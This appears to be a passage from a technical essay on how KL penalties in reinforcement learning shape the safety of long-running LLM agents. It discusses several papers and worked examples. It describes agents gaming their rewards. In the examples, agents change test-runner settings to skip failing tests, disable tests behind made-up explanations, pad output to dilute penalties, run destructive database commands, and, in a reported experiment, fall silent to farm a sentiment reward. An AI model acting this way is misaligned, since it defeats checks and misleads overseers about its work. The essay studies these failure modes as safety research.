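A summed penalty can even discourage an agent from skipping a check. Suppose the reference model runs the full test suite before finishing in 90% of its attempts. An agent that never runs it must diverge from the reference model by at least log 10, or about 2.3 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.12 reward units at β = 0.05. An agent that always runs it must diverge by only 0.11 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.005. The KL penalty favours the longer trajectory here, and works against a check only if the reference model seldom makes it.

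To reach this optimum, though, the model must differ from the reference where that is useful and match it everywhere else. The same weights produce its predictions in every context, so an update that makes a useful tool call more likely can also slightly shift the predictions at thousands of other positions. The penalty applies to these shifts until further training reverses them. A leftover divergence of 0.0005 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 50,000 tokens, or 1.25 reward units, which is more than the whole reward for the task. Training may reduce this penalty more easily by making the agent stop early, which can take a change at a single decision, than by correcting thousands of small shifts.

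### How divergence is spread over tokens

Whether that happens depends on how much divergence remains at ordinary positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position in the trained models' answers to competition maths problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats.

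A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, a method that has no KL term, showed near-zero divergence from the original model at more than 83% of positions. For a version trained with a more restrictive recipe, SimpleRL, the figure was over 98%. Divergence was on average highest at the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end, though individual answers varied widely. The few divergent positions had a large effect on accuracy. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers raised accuracy to the trained model's level, and a similarly small swap in the other direction removed the gain.

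These results show that a model can stay close to its starting point at most positions even without a KL penalty, but total KL may still grow with length. If 2% of positions diverge at every length, 10 diverge in 500 tokens and 1,000 in 50,000. The team's plot of divergence by position can't show whether this happens, because it gives each position as a fraction of the answer's length. A near-zero divergence may also be as large as 0.0005 nats, which is enough to matter in a long trajectory.

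*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) measured the KL for a chatbot trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The KL was high in the first tokens and fell substantially afterwards. If agents also diverged mostly early, while choosing a plan, the total KL would level off and averaging would have little length effect to correct. But an agent makes new decisions after every tool result, so it may diverge again late in a trajectory.

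*TurnOPD* (2026) measured KL at each turn of agent rollouts, between the agent and a teacher model rather than a reference model. In searches that require combining several facts, failed rollouts had higher KL than successful ones. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, successful rollouts often had higher KL, especially in later turns. The paper attributes this to failed agents falling into loops or repetitive templates, where both the agent and the teacher can easily predict the next token.

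None of these studies measures KL to the reference model over tens of thousands of generated tokens. A developer could measure it for many trajectories from one checkpoint and plot total KL against T. If the total hardly rises with T, a summed penalty does little to discourage long trajectories, and the main reason for averaging disappears.

### What averaging does to a single dangerous decision

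Averaging reduces the penalty for a brief, large departure from the reference model as the trajectory gets longer. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.0001 to a command that deletes a production database. Raising that probability to nearly 1 adds about log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, to the summed KL. With β = 0.05, a summed penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reward at any length. An averaged penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 × 500 = 25 subtracts the same amount at 500 tokens, but only 25 × 9.2/50,000 = 0.0046 at 50,000 tokens.

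The table applies the earlier odds formula to this decision, assuming that all trajectories have the same length and the agent has one chance to run the command.

| Tokens (T) | Cost with a summed penalty | Cost with an averaged penalty | Optimal probability with averaging, g − c = 0.1 | Optimal probability with averaging, g − c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07% | 0.001% |
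| 5,000 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 99.998% | about 2 in 10 trillion |
| 50,000 | 0.46 | 0.0046 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

The probabilities in the first row hold at every length if the penalty is summed, but if it is averaged, the outcome in long trajectories depends almost entirely on whether c exceeds g. If the command brings a net gain of 0.1, its optimal probability rises above one half at about 2,300 tokens. Averaging therefore removes most of the KL penalty's protection against acts the developer overlooked, because c is zero for those acts.

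A limit on average KL also gives a weaker guarantee as trajectories lengthen, because the total KL it allows grows with length. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows this for single turns, and *Distill Where the Student Goes* shows it for whole answers. Both papers use Pinsker's inequality, which states that the probability of any event differs between two models by at most the square root of half their total KL. This bound is informative about the probability of a violation only if the total is below 2 nats. The average must then be below 0.001 nats per token at 2,048 tokens, and below 0.00004 at 50,000.

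An agent can lower the penalty further by padding its output. If the agent in the example writes another 50,000 tokens that match the reference model's predictions, the penalty for the dangerous command halves to 0.0023. Repetitive text would work, since a model can predict it almost perfectly once the pattern is established, as in the ALFWorld loops. Ye and colleagues saw models repeat themselves to collect the exploration reward, so reinforcement learning can find this kind of behaviour when longer outputs earn more reward.

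Some ways of computing the average even reward length directly. The simplest KL estimate, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, is correct on average for the summed KL, but not after it is divided by a varying length. Suppose the reference model takes a 500-token trajectory and a 50,000-token trajectory equally often, and both earn the same reward. With the exact per-token KL, the best policy also takes them equally often. With the simple estimate and a coefficient of 25, it takes the long one about 81% of the time. Making the short trajectory rarer gives it a negative log-ratio, which counts as a bonus. The trainer divides that bonus by only 500, but divides the penalty from the long trajectory's positive log-ratio by 50,000. The never-negative estimator from *DeepSeekMath* avoids this problem.

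A developer could instead divide by a number that all trajectories share. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trains long-horizon agents with a loss divided by the total number of agent tokens in the batch, on the grounds that dividing by each trajectory's own length gives less weight to long episodes in which the agent recovers from errors. The method divides both the reward term and the KL term, as GRPO does when it divides by trajectory length, so the balance between them stays the same. If only the KL penalty were divided by a shared number, the average penalty would stay steady as tasks lengthen, and the agent would gain almost nothing by padding one trajectory. However, longer trajectories in a batch would again incur a larger KL penalty than shorter ones with the same per-token divergence, and in a batch of 50,000-token trajectories the dangerous command would still add only 0.0046 to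 the penalty.

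## The case for closeness to a safe reference model as the safety signal

On the third view, a KL penalty that grows with length helps safety. If the reference model already behaves safely, each departure from it is weak evidence that something has gone wrong, and the total KL adds up this evidence over the trajectory. The penalty needs no checker and no list of forbidden acts, so it also covers violations the developer never thought of.

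Suppose the developer subtracts c when the coding agent edits a test file, and the agent instead changes the test runner's settings so that it skips the failing test. The checker doesn't cover the settings, so c is zero and only the KL penalty discourages the change. If the reference model makes this change in 1 of every 1,000 trajectories, an agent that makes it almost every time must diverge from the reference model by about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.05, this subtracts 0.35 from the reward, which outweighs a gain of 0.2 from the violation but not a gain of 1.

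The total KL can also grow with each repeated violation, whereas a fixed penalty applied once does not deter violations after the first. If the reference model has a 1% chance of committing each of twenty acts, independently of the others, an agent that commits all twenty diverges by 20 × log 100, or 92 nats. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is then 4.6. The penalty could be much smaller if the acts are not independent, since a reference model with one violation already in its context may give the next one a far higher probability.

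KL also has an advantage over other measures of closeness because it becomes infinite if the trained model does something to which the reference model gives zero probability, so any finite limit rules such acts out. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability the trained model has moved from some trajectories to others. Moving 5% of the probability to an act counts the same towards this limit whether the reference model does it often or never, so the trained model gains most by moving probability to whatever earns the most reward. The paper proves that under such a limit only reward-maximising actions become more probable than they were in the reference model, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions a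 developer fears.

### What a limit on total KL guarantees

By Pinsker's inequality, the trained model's violation rate can exceed the reference model's by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, so if the reference model violates in 1% of trajectories, the trained model violates in at most 11%. At 100 nats the limit is √50, or about 7, which places no restriction on the violation rate because a probability cannot exceed 1.

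A sharper limit takes account of how rarely the reference model violates. Sort all trajectories into two groups, violating and clean. Grouping can only reduce a KL divergence, so if the violation rate is q under the reference model and p under the trained one,

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ total KL.

The table gives the highest p that satisfies this.

| Total KL (nats) | Largest increase allowed by Pinsker | Highest rate if the reference rate is 1% | Highest rate if the reference rate is 1 in a million |
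|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | no limit | 58% | 18% |
| 10 | no limit | 100% | 76% |
| 20 | no limit | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | no limit | 100% | 100% |

A very safe reference model therefore extends the useful range only from 2 nats to about 14. At 100 nats, which the running example reaches at 50,000 tokens, the trained model could violate every time unless the reference model's violation rate were below about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The agent would have to average 0.0000004 nats per token to stay at 0.02 nats over the same length.

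Such a tight limit would also prevent most of the learning, because the inequality holds for any event, including passing the tests. If the reference model passes 20% of the time, a trained model within 0.02 nats of it can pass at most 28% of the time. Raising the pass rate to 90% takes at least 1.15 nats, which is enough to let a violation rate of 1% grow to 39%. The 39% is a worst case, in which all of the divergence goes toward violations. The guarantee is weak because the total KL does not separate divergence that raises the pass rate from divergence that raises the violation rate.

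Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out how much KL a given β permits. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check such as a test suite supplies a reward of 0 or 1. Their bound resembles the earlier ceiling on the KL penalty at the optimum, but it holds at every point in training, provided that training follows the exact gradient:

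total KL ≤ starting KL + (1 − starting pass rate)/β.

If training begins at the reference model, the starting KL is zero. With β = 0.05 and a starting pass rate of 20%, the total KL stays below 16 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound on the violation rate. Guaranteeing that the violation rate rises by at most 10 points would require β = 40, and the optimal policy would then pass only 20.4% of the time. Real training follows noisy gradient estimates, so even the 16-nat limit is only a guide.

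Moya and colleagues apply the bound to accepted errors, which are wrong answers that the checker rewards. They point out that the KL penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. They also prove that no method using only the checker's rewards and the model's own probabilities can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the right and wrong labels are swapped in any mixed set of accepted answers, the checker's rewards and the KL penalty stay the same, so training proceeds identically. An update that reduced the wrong answers under the original labels reduces the right ones under the swapped labels.

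A supporter of the third view can reply that the theorem assumes nothing about the reference model, whereas the developer knows that model behaves safely, which would rule out many of the swapped labellings. The reply is sound, but the case for the KL penalty then depends entirely on whether the reference model is safe in the situations the agent reaches.

### Does training near a safe model keep it safe?

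The most direct evidence for the view comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They asked whether training on maths or code with verifiable rewards and a KL penalty weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. Their theory assumes that each answer follows one of a finite set of token paths, each with its own probability of success and its own probability of being safe. As in the formula for P*, the optimal policy reweights each path by

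w = exp(success probability/β)

The change in the average safety probability is then

Cov(safety, w) / E[w],

with the covariance and the average both taken under the reference model. If safety and success are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged.

This result holds for every positive β, so when reward and safety are independent, a KL coefficient of 0.001 preserves safety at the optimum as well as a coefficient of 1. Safety is preserved because of that independence rather than the strength of the KL penalty. Without independence, Cho and colleagues bound the change in safety by the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. This bound is weaker than Pinsker's and becomes uninformative by the time the KL divergence reaches 0.69 nats.

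Independence is plausible when the reward comes from maths problems and the safety test consists of requests for hate speech, but much less so for an agent whose violations help it succeed. Suppose that the reference model violates in 1% of trajectories and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 1% of the time. With no penalty c, the optimal violation rate is 2.6% at β = 1, 26% at β = 0.25 and 50% at β = 0.05. A stronger KL penalty reduces violations here, but it also limits learning, since the corresponding pass rates are 5%, 53% and nearly 100%.

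For the experiments, Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after training. Six had gone through reinforcement learning with GRPO or a related algorithm, REINFORCE++. Two others, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, had learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions. All of them answered harmful prompts from five benchmarks:

- I-CoNa, with 178 instructions to produce hate speech
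- I-Controversial, with 40 prompts on polarising topics
- I-PhysicalSafety, with 100 unsafe instructions about physical risks
- Q-Harm, with 100 harmful questions
- I-BeaverTails, with 1,000 harmful prompts of many kinds

One automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 4, and another labelled it harmful or harmless. After reinforcement learning, the average score fell by 0.019 and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the average score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful answers rose by 24.8 percentage points.

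The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is large, but the averages hide some changes in individual models. On I-BeaverTails, the share of harmful answers from the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning. Part of the average improvement came from a maths model moving away from an unsafe reference. The model initially gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the I-BeaverTails prompts, and two training runs reduced this to 52.6% and 38%.

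The experiments also cannot show that the KL penalty was responsible. The ablations varied the algorithm, the model size and the training task, but not the penalty's coefficient, β. For the models the team trained itself, β was 0.0001 at 7 billion parameters and 0.001 at 32 billion. At these values, the bound from Moya and colleagues would allow hundreds or thousands of nats of KL divergence. Every test was a single prompt with no tools, so the models had no opportunity to raise their reward by acting unsafely.

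### When the reference model is only partly safe

A penalty for moving away from the reference model also preserves that model's flaws. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a method that trains models to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The method rewards only low entropy, meaning confidence about each next token. It works because models that already have safety training tend to be more confident when they refuse harmful requests than when they comply. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised the average share of attacks resisted across twenty kinds of attack from 84.3% to 99.1%.

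The team then varied β, with the KL term in the loss and averaged over each answer's length.

| β | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | 93.6% |

Doubling β from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the share of successful attacks from 1.7% to 6.4%. But with the weakest penalty, β = 0.0001, the model lost 5.6 points on BBH, a test of general reasoning, and 3.7 points on the coding test HumanEval. Shen and colleagues attribute these losses to overfitting to refusals. In this experiment the KL penalty protected the model's general abilities while the reward made it safer, nearly the reverse of the roles that the third view gives them.

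The choice of which checkpoint to use as the reference matters too. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured unsafe answers at successive training stages of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with publicly released intermediate checkpoints. On the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning to follow instructions. Some recipes start reinforcement learning directly from a base model. If that model also serves as the reference, the KL penalty keeps the agent close to a model that, in OLMo 3's case, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests.

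### Closeness in one context does not carry over to another

Trainers measure KL on the prompts they train on, so a bound on the violation rate applies only to those prompts. Latif and colleagues illustrate the problem with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. They trained it with GRPO to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, using β = 0.04 and a system prompt that reminded the model to assess each request. They then tested it without the system prompt, because users of an open model may not include one.

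During training, the average logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token over responses of roughly 750 to 790 tokens, or at most 1.5 nats per response. With that total, Pinsker's inequality only limits the change in the share of unsafe responses to 87 percentage points, even under the training prompt. It gives no limit for conversations without the system prompt, because nobody measured the KL there. The measured share of unsafe responses went from 15.4% to 15.3%. Accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 93% to 88%, partly because more responses ended without an answer, but the drop was just short of statistical significance.

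KL is measured only in situations that occur during training, so the penalty does nothing to prevent a change to the weights that alters the model's output only in other situations. For an agent trained on small repositories with test suites, those situations might include working on a production server or talking with an annoyed customer.

One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights, since this penalty does not depend on the prompts. Latif and colleagues also trained the model with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and keeps a reward-weighted average of them. Without a pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe share fell by 1.7 points, which could be chance. With the pull, it fell by 5.5 points, to 9.9%. This is some evidence that staying close to the starting model helps safety, though closeness here is measured in the weights and not the outputs.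 The result comes from one training run per method, and the same language model supplied the safety reward and judged the test.

### Why an imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

The reference models discussed so far have been more or less safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can fail even when the reference model learned only from people who always behaved well. A developer would like the agent to act like those people, but the penalty can only keep it close to a model that predicts what they would do.

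An agent can be far from a trusted person even if it exactly matches a model trained to imitate that person. Suppose that a trusted engineer never deletes a database, but her imitator gives deletion a probability of 1% because its training data do not rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator has zero KL from it but infinite KL from the engineer, since the agent sometimes does what she never does. Training the imitator makes the KL from the engineer to the imitator small, which limits how often it gives too little probability to what she would do, but it can still give some probability to acts she would refuse.

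The main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. It describes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. A hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a program starts with a weight of 2^-n, and the imitator updates the weights as evidence arrives.

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted the demonstrator well so far, and any event that has not yet happened.
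2. Build a second hypothesis that behaves identically until the event and then acts to obtain nearly the maximum reward. It needs only a few extra lines of program, to recognise the event, compute the reward and search for a good policy. Call the extra length Δ bits.
3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. The second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight.
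4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the demonstrator turning into a reward maximiser. An agent that does exactly this has a total KL of at most about 0.69 × Δ nats.

If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the total KL is at most 14 nats, so the penalty is at most 0.7 reward units at β = 0.05. This bound does not depend on the length of the trajectory after the event or on the amount of training data. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

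The theorem does not directly describe real agents, because the ideal imitator it assumes is impossible to compute and a language model only approximates careful prediction of this kind. The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and a low KL penalty exists, but not that training would find it. It also matters for safety only where near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for a capable agent that could interfere with its own reward. They ran an experiment to test whether the central mechanism, a switch to some simple behaviour with little KL penalty, appears in practice.

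### The teacher who stopped talking

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and the agent played the teacher. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The agent trained with PPO, and the reference model was also the Mixtral base model.

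Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual constant penalty per token but could not tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They replaced the penalty with a KL budget, a hard limit on the total KL of an episode. They built this budget into the agent's architecture and raised it gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats.

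With a budget of B nats, an agent can make any course of behaviour almost certain if the reference model gives it a probability of at least e^(−B). This threshold is about 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats and 1 in 485 million for 20. A high reward cannot justify exceeding the budget, whereas it can outweigh a penalty with coefficient β. The developer must still choose B, with the same trade-off as before between room to learn and room to misbehave.

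With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Short turns also let the agent collect more rewards in 256 tokens. The first few empty messages used much of the budget, but the reference model then predicted that the pattern would continue, so further empty messages added very little KL. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to save room, which again caused basically a one-time increase in KL. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of the budget to move towards silence and had moderate success.

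GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. A silent teacher is only a mild failure, but the people behind the training data would hardly ever have produced it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student in distress. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the people the base model imitates, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base model.

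They then lengthened the conversation and kept the total KL budget the same, which lowers the average KL per token. The lower average did not make the agent look more like the reference model. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats, and it rose with 20 nats because more of the conversation came after the switch.

The experiment is a limited test of the theorem. The agent's strategy was simple for reasons particular to this reward, so the claim that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple remains untested. The study included only seven training runs, and the team discarded one because the agent had learned too little. Also, 256 tokens is much shorter than a long-running agent's trajectory.

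### Divergence can stop growing while the behaviour continues

In the silent teacher example, total KL does not rise evenly with length. If an early switch adds 15 nats and the agent then matches the reference model's predictions, its average falls from 0.03 nats per token at 500 tokens to 0.0003 at 50,000. A developer who monitors the average would see the agent apparently returning to normal, whereas the total would stay at 15 nats and still reflect the switch.

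But the total does not keep growing at the same rate, which weakens the case for using the KL penalty to penalize repeated violations. In the earlier example, twenty violations that each had a 1% chance under the reference model added 92 nats. Suppose instead that the first violation has a 1% chance and that, once it is in the context, the reference model gives each later one a 50% chance. The twenty then add 4.6 + 19 × 0.69, or about 18 nats, and the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.9 instead of 4.6. If the reference model always continues the pattern, only the first violation adds to the total, and the KL penalty behaves like a fixed penalty applied once.

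The per-token KL compares the agent with the reference model in the context the agent has already created. After 40,000 tokens, that context may contain a disabled test, a made-up explanation for it and several results that depend on it. A reference model that refuses to disable tests in a fresh conversation may well continue the work from that point, in which case the penalty for continuing is close to zero.

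It is largely unknown how safe reference models are at that point. The closest evidence comes from Latif and colleagues, who gave Qwen3 models harmful requests with thinking mode off and on. The weights were the same in both modes, but with thinking on, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, from 47.1% to 52.8% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest (8 billion), though the difference for the largest could be due to chance. A model can thus be less safe after writing a long passage of text than before it. However, thinking mode changes more than the length of the context, and the test used single requests rather than agent tasks.

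A developer could measure the effect by cutting the trained agent's trajectories at various points and letting the reference model continue from each cut. If the reference model's violation rate stays low after 40,000 tokens, including in trajectories where the agent has already committed a violation, the KL penalty still favours safe behaviour. If the rate climbs, the reference model is a safe guide only near the beginning of a trajectory. Running the reference model on long tasks from the start would not answer the question, because it would seldom reach the contexts that the trained agent does.

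### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference model. The new reference model is an imitator that keeps a set of its most credible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than averaging over its hypotheses. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

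Suppose two hypotheses about the engineer are equally credible. Under one, she commits her change with probability 0.7, runs more tests with probability 0.3 and never deletes the database. Under the other, she commits with probability 0.5, runs more tests with probability 0.3 and deletes the database with probability 0.2. An ordinary imitator averages the two and gives deletion a probability of 0.1. The cautious imitator gives 0.5 to committing, 0.3 to testing and 0 to deletion, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

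If the true description of the engineer is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than she does. An agent's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from her, so limiting its KL from the imitator also limits its KL from her. An agent with finite KL from the imitator never takes an action that she never takes. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the developer makes the set large enough.

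However, nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic. A limit on KL from a cautious imitator may also leave an agent with few permitted actions in unfamiliar situations, where it would have to stop and ask for help. Cohen and others proved in earlier work that these requests become rare over time, but the remaining ones could still be a serious problem for an agent meant to run for thousands of turns without supervision. The limit might also keep the agent from finding good solutions that no person would have tried.

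## The case for a weak KL term and explicit safety rewards

The fourth view holds that the KL coefficient β should be small or zero, because the KL penalty slows learning on long tasks, and that the developer should state safety directly in the reward. A safety penalty applies only to the departures from the reference model that the developer objects to, while the KL penalty applies to every departure, including those that make the agent better at its work. On this view, the developer also doesn't need a reference model that is safe in every situation, which nobody yet knows how to build.

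The odds formula supports part of this view, since a smaller β makes violations rarer wherever the safety penalty c exceeds the violation gain g. But a smaller β also makes the outcome far more sensitive to mistakes in the reward. Suppose an oversight leaves a violation with a net gain of 0.01 reward units. This gain multiplies the odds of the violation by about 1.2 at β = 0.05, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.001. A developer who weakens the KL term therefore has to make c larger than g for every kind of violation, including those that bring only a tiny gain.

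### Does the KL term slow learning?

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) give the clearest report of slower learning. They trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The agent wrote a kernel, received the test and timing results, and tried again, for up to four turns. Each turn was limited to about 16,000 tokens at first and 22,000 later in training, so a full attempt could eventually reach about 88,000. The agent saw only summaries of its reasoning from earlier turns. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard PyTorch version, and an incorrect one earned nothing.

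Long training runs ended in repetitive nonsense. The first symptom was that the model's reasoning, which had always opened with "Okay," began to open with variants such as "Okay Amigos". The team added a KL penalty to the loss, with β at 0.001 and 0.01, to hold the model closer to its starting point. The penalty slowed learning and did not improve stability. The reward plateaued with β = 0.001 but not with β = 0. Clipping the gradients hard and dividing the loss by a constant length worked better, delaying the nonsense until step 100.

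The plateau is puzzling because at β = 0.001 one unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence, and a penalty that small should hardly change the best policy. If the plateau was not chance, the KL term probably slowed the model's progress towards that policy. The evidence is also weak, because the comparison relies on one run at β = 0.001 in a recipe that was already unstable.

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, found that the KL term had almost no effect at the same β. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems under three rewards, with and without the term. One of the rewards, which they designed, favours answers that are much more probable with the question than without it, which tends to make answers concise.

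| Reward | Accuracy with β = 0.001 | Accuracy with β = 0 | Mean tokens with β = 0.001 | Mean tokens with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.4% | 54.0% | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 52.6% | 52.8% | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and the self-aligned reward | 54.1% | 53.3% | 602 | 560 |

Every accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and the results include no measure of spread between runs. Han and colleagues still interpret them as showing that, without the KL term, the model moved further towards whatever dominated its reward, which was accuracy in the first two rows and brevity in the third. If that is right, removing the KL term makes the model pursue what its reward measures more strongly, with less protection for anything the reward omits.

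These answers averaged fewer than 800 tokens, so the two studies fit the idea that a KL term does more harm on long tasks. But the studies also differ in model, task and reward, any of which could explain the contrast.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek says that different domains benefit from different KL strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics. It gives no coefficients with this advice and does not name the domains that need a stronger penalty. DeepSeek keeps the KL term in the loss, with a corrected estimator, and trains on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage.

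None of this evidence concerns safety. Baronio and colleagues measured kernel scores and stability, Han and colleagues measured accuracy and length, and DeepSeek's remark was about performance. The closest evidence on safety is the jailbreak experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which the model trained with the weakest KL penalty resisted attacks best but lost some general ability.

Developers that have disclosed their methods differ on the KL term. DeepSeek tunes its term, while according to Lambert, the makers of GLM-5 and the Kimi models have dropped theirs from agent training. All three release their models' weights, and their choices do not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use KL penalties in training their own agents.

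### Three safety recipes for tool-using agents

If the KL term is weak, the reward has to provide the safety signal, which developers can design in very different ways. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a framework in which a language model compares whole trajectories. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses fixed rules to check each action as the agent takes it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach agents not to use a more powerful tool than the task requires.

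| Recipe | Trajectory length | Safety signal | KL term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, March 2026 | Up to 20 turns, with a limit of 5,000 response tokens | 0 to 3 points per trajectory, from pairwise comparisons | β = 0.001, in the loss | Harm score went from 0.18 to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.09 to 0.08 for Qwen3-4B and 0.06 to 0.09 for Phi-4 |
| Li and Shi, July 2026 | About 13 productive commands per episode | A penalty for each forbidden action, of a size the main text does not give | No coefficient in the main text | 0.66 violations per episode, against 3.71 with the task reward alone |
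| Yang and colleagues, June 2026 | Up to 5 turns in the benchmark | Training to prefer the least powerful tool that suffices | β = 0.05, to a frozen fine-tuned model | Substantially fewer unnecessary calls to powerful tools |

The table cannot show which β is safest, because the recipes differ in nearly everything else. The two penalties are most likely to conflict on long tasks, but nobody measured the safety of the kernel-writing agent, which could produce up to about 88,000 tokens. The agents whose safety was measured had much shorter tasks.

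### A judge that compares trajectories

A MOSAIC agent makes a plan, optionally writes out a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses. It produces four trajectories for each training task. GPT-4o judges every pair, and a trajectory earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie. Agarwal and colleagues argue that scoring each trajectory separately blurs an important difference between an agent that refuses a malicious instruction immediately and one that follows it for several steps before stopping, since both end with a refusal.

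The signal ranges from 0 to 3 whether the agent takes two turns or twenty, so, like the fixed safety penalty, it does not scale with the number of turns. It is also purely relative. The points in a group of four always add up to 6, and if all four trajectories are harmful, the least harmful can still earn 3.

The KL term is tiny, but a length penalty can still outweigh the safety signal. At the running example's 0.002 nats per token, 5,000 tokens add 10 nats, which at β = 0.001 subtracts only 0.01 points. But the recipe also subtracts (L − 400)/400 points for a turn of L tokens once L exceeds 400. A single turn of 1,600 tokens therefore loses 3 points, which equals the gap between the best and worst safety scores. A developer who drops the KL penalty to protect the safety signal also has to check the other penalties that grow with length.

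The results depended on what each model did wrong before training. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks after training, up from 74%, but its completion rate on harmless tasks in a separate benchmark fell from 90% to 84%. Phi-4 was overcautious at first, refusing 43% of harmless tasks. Training cut this to 19%, but its refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%. The judge is instructed to prefer helpful completion in borderline cases, so the reward pushed this model towards more risk.

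Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that scored one trajectory at a time. This model refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the model trained on pairwise comparisons, and its harm score was 0.14 rather than 0.09. They credit the pairwise comparisons for the difference. However, the single-trajectory judge could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", while the comparisons gave several grades, so a finer scale might account for some of the gain. In one training run, the pairwise judge also preferred whichever trajectory came first about 60% of the time, which adds noise to the reward even though the order was random.

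### Penalties on checkable actions

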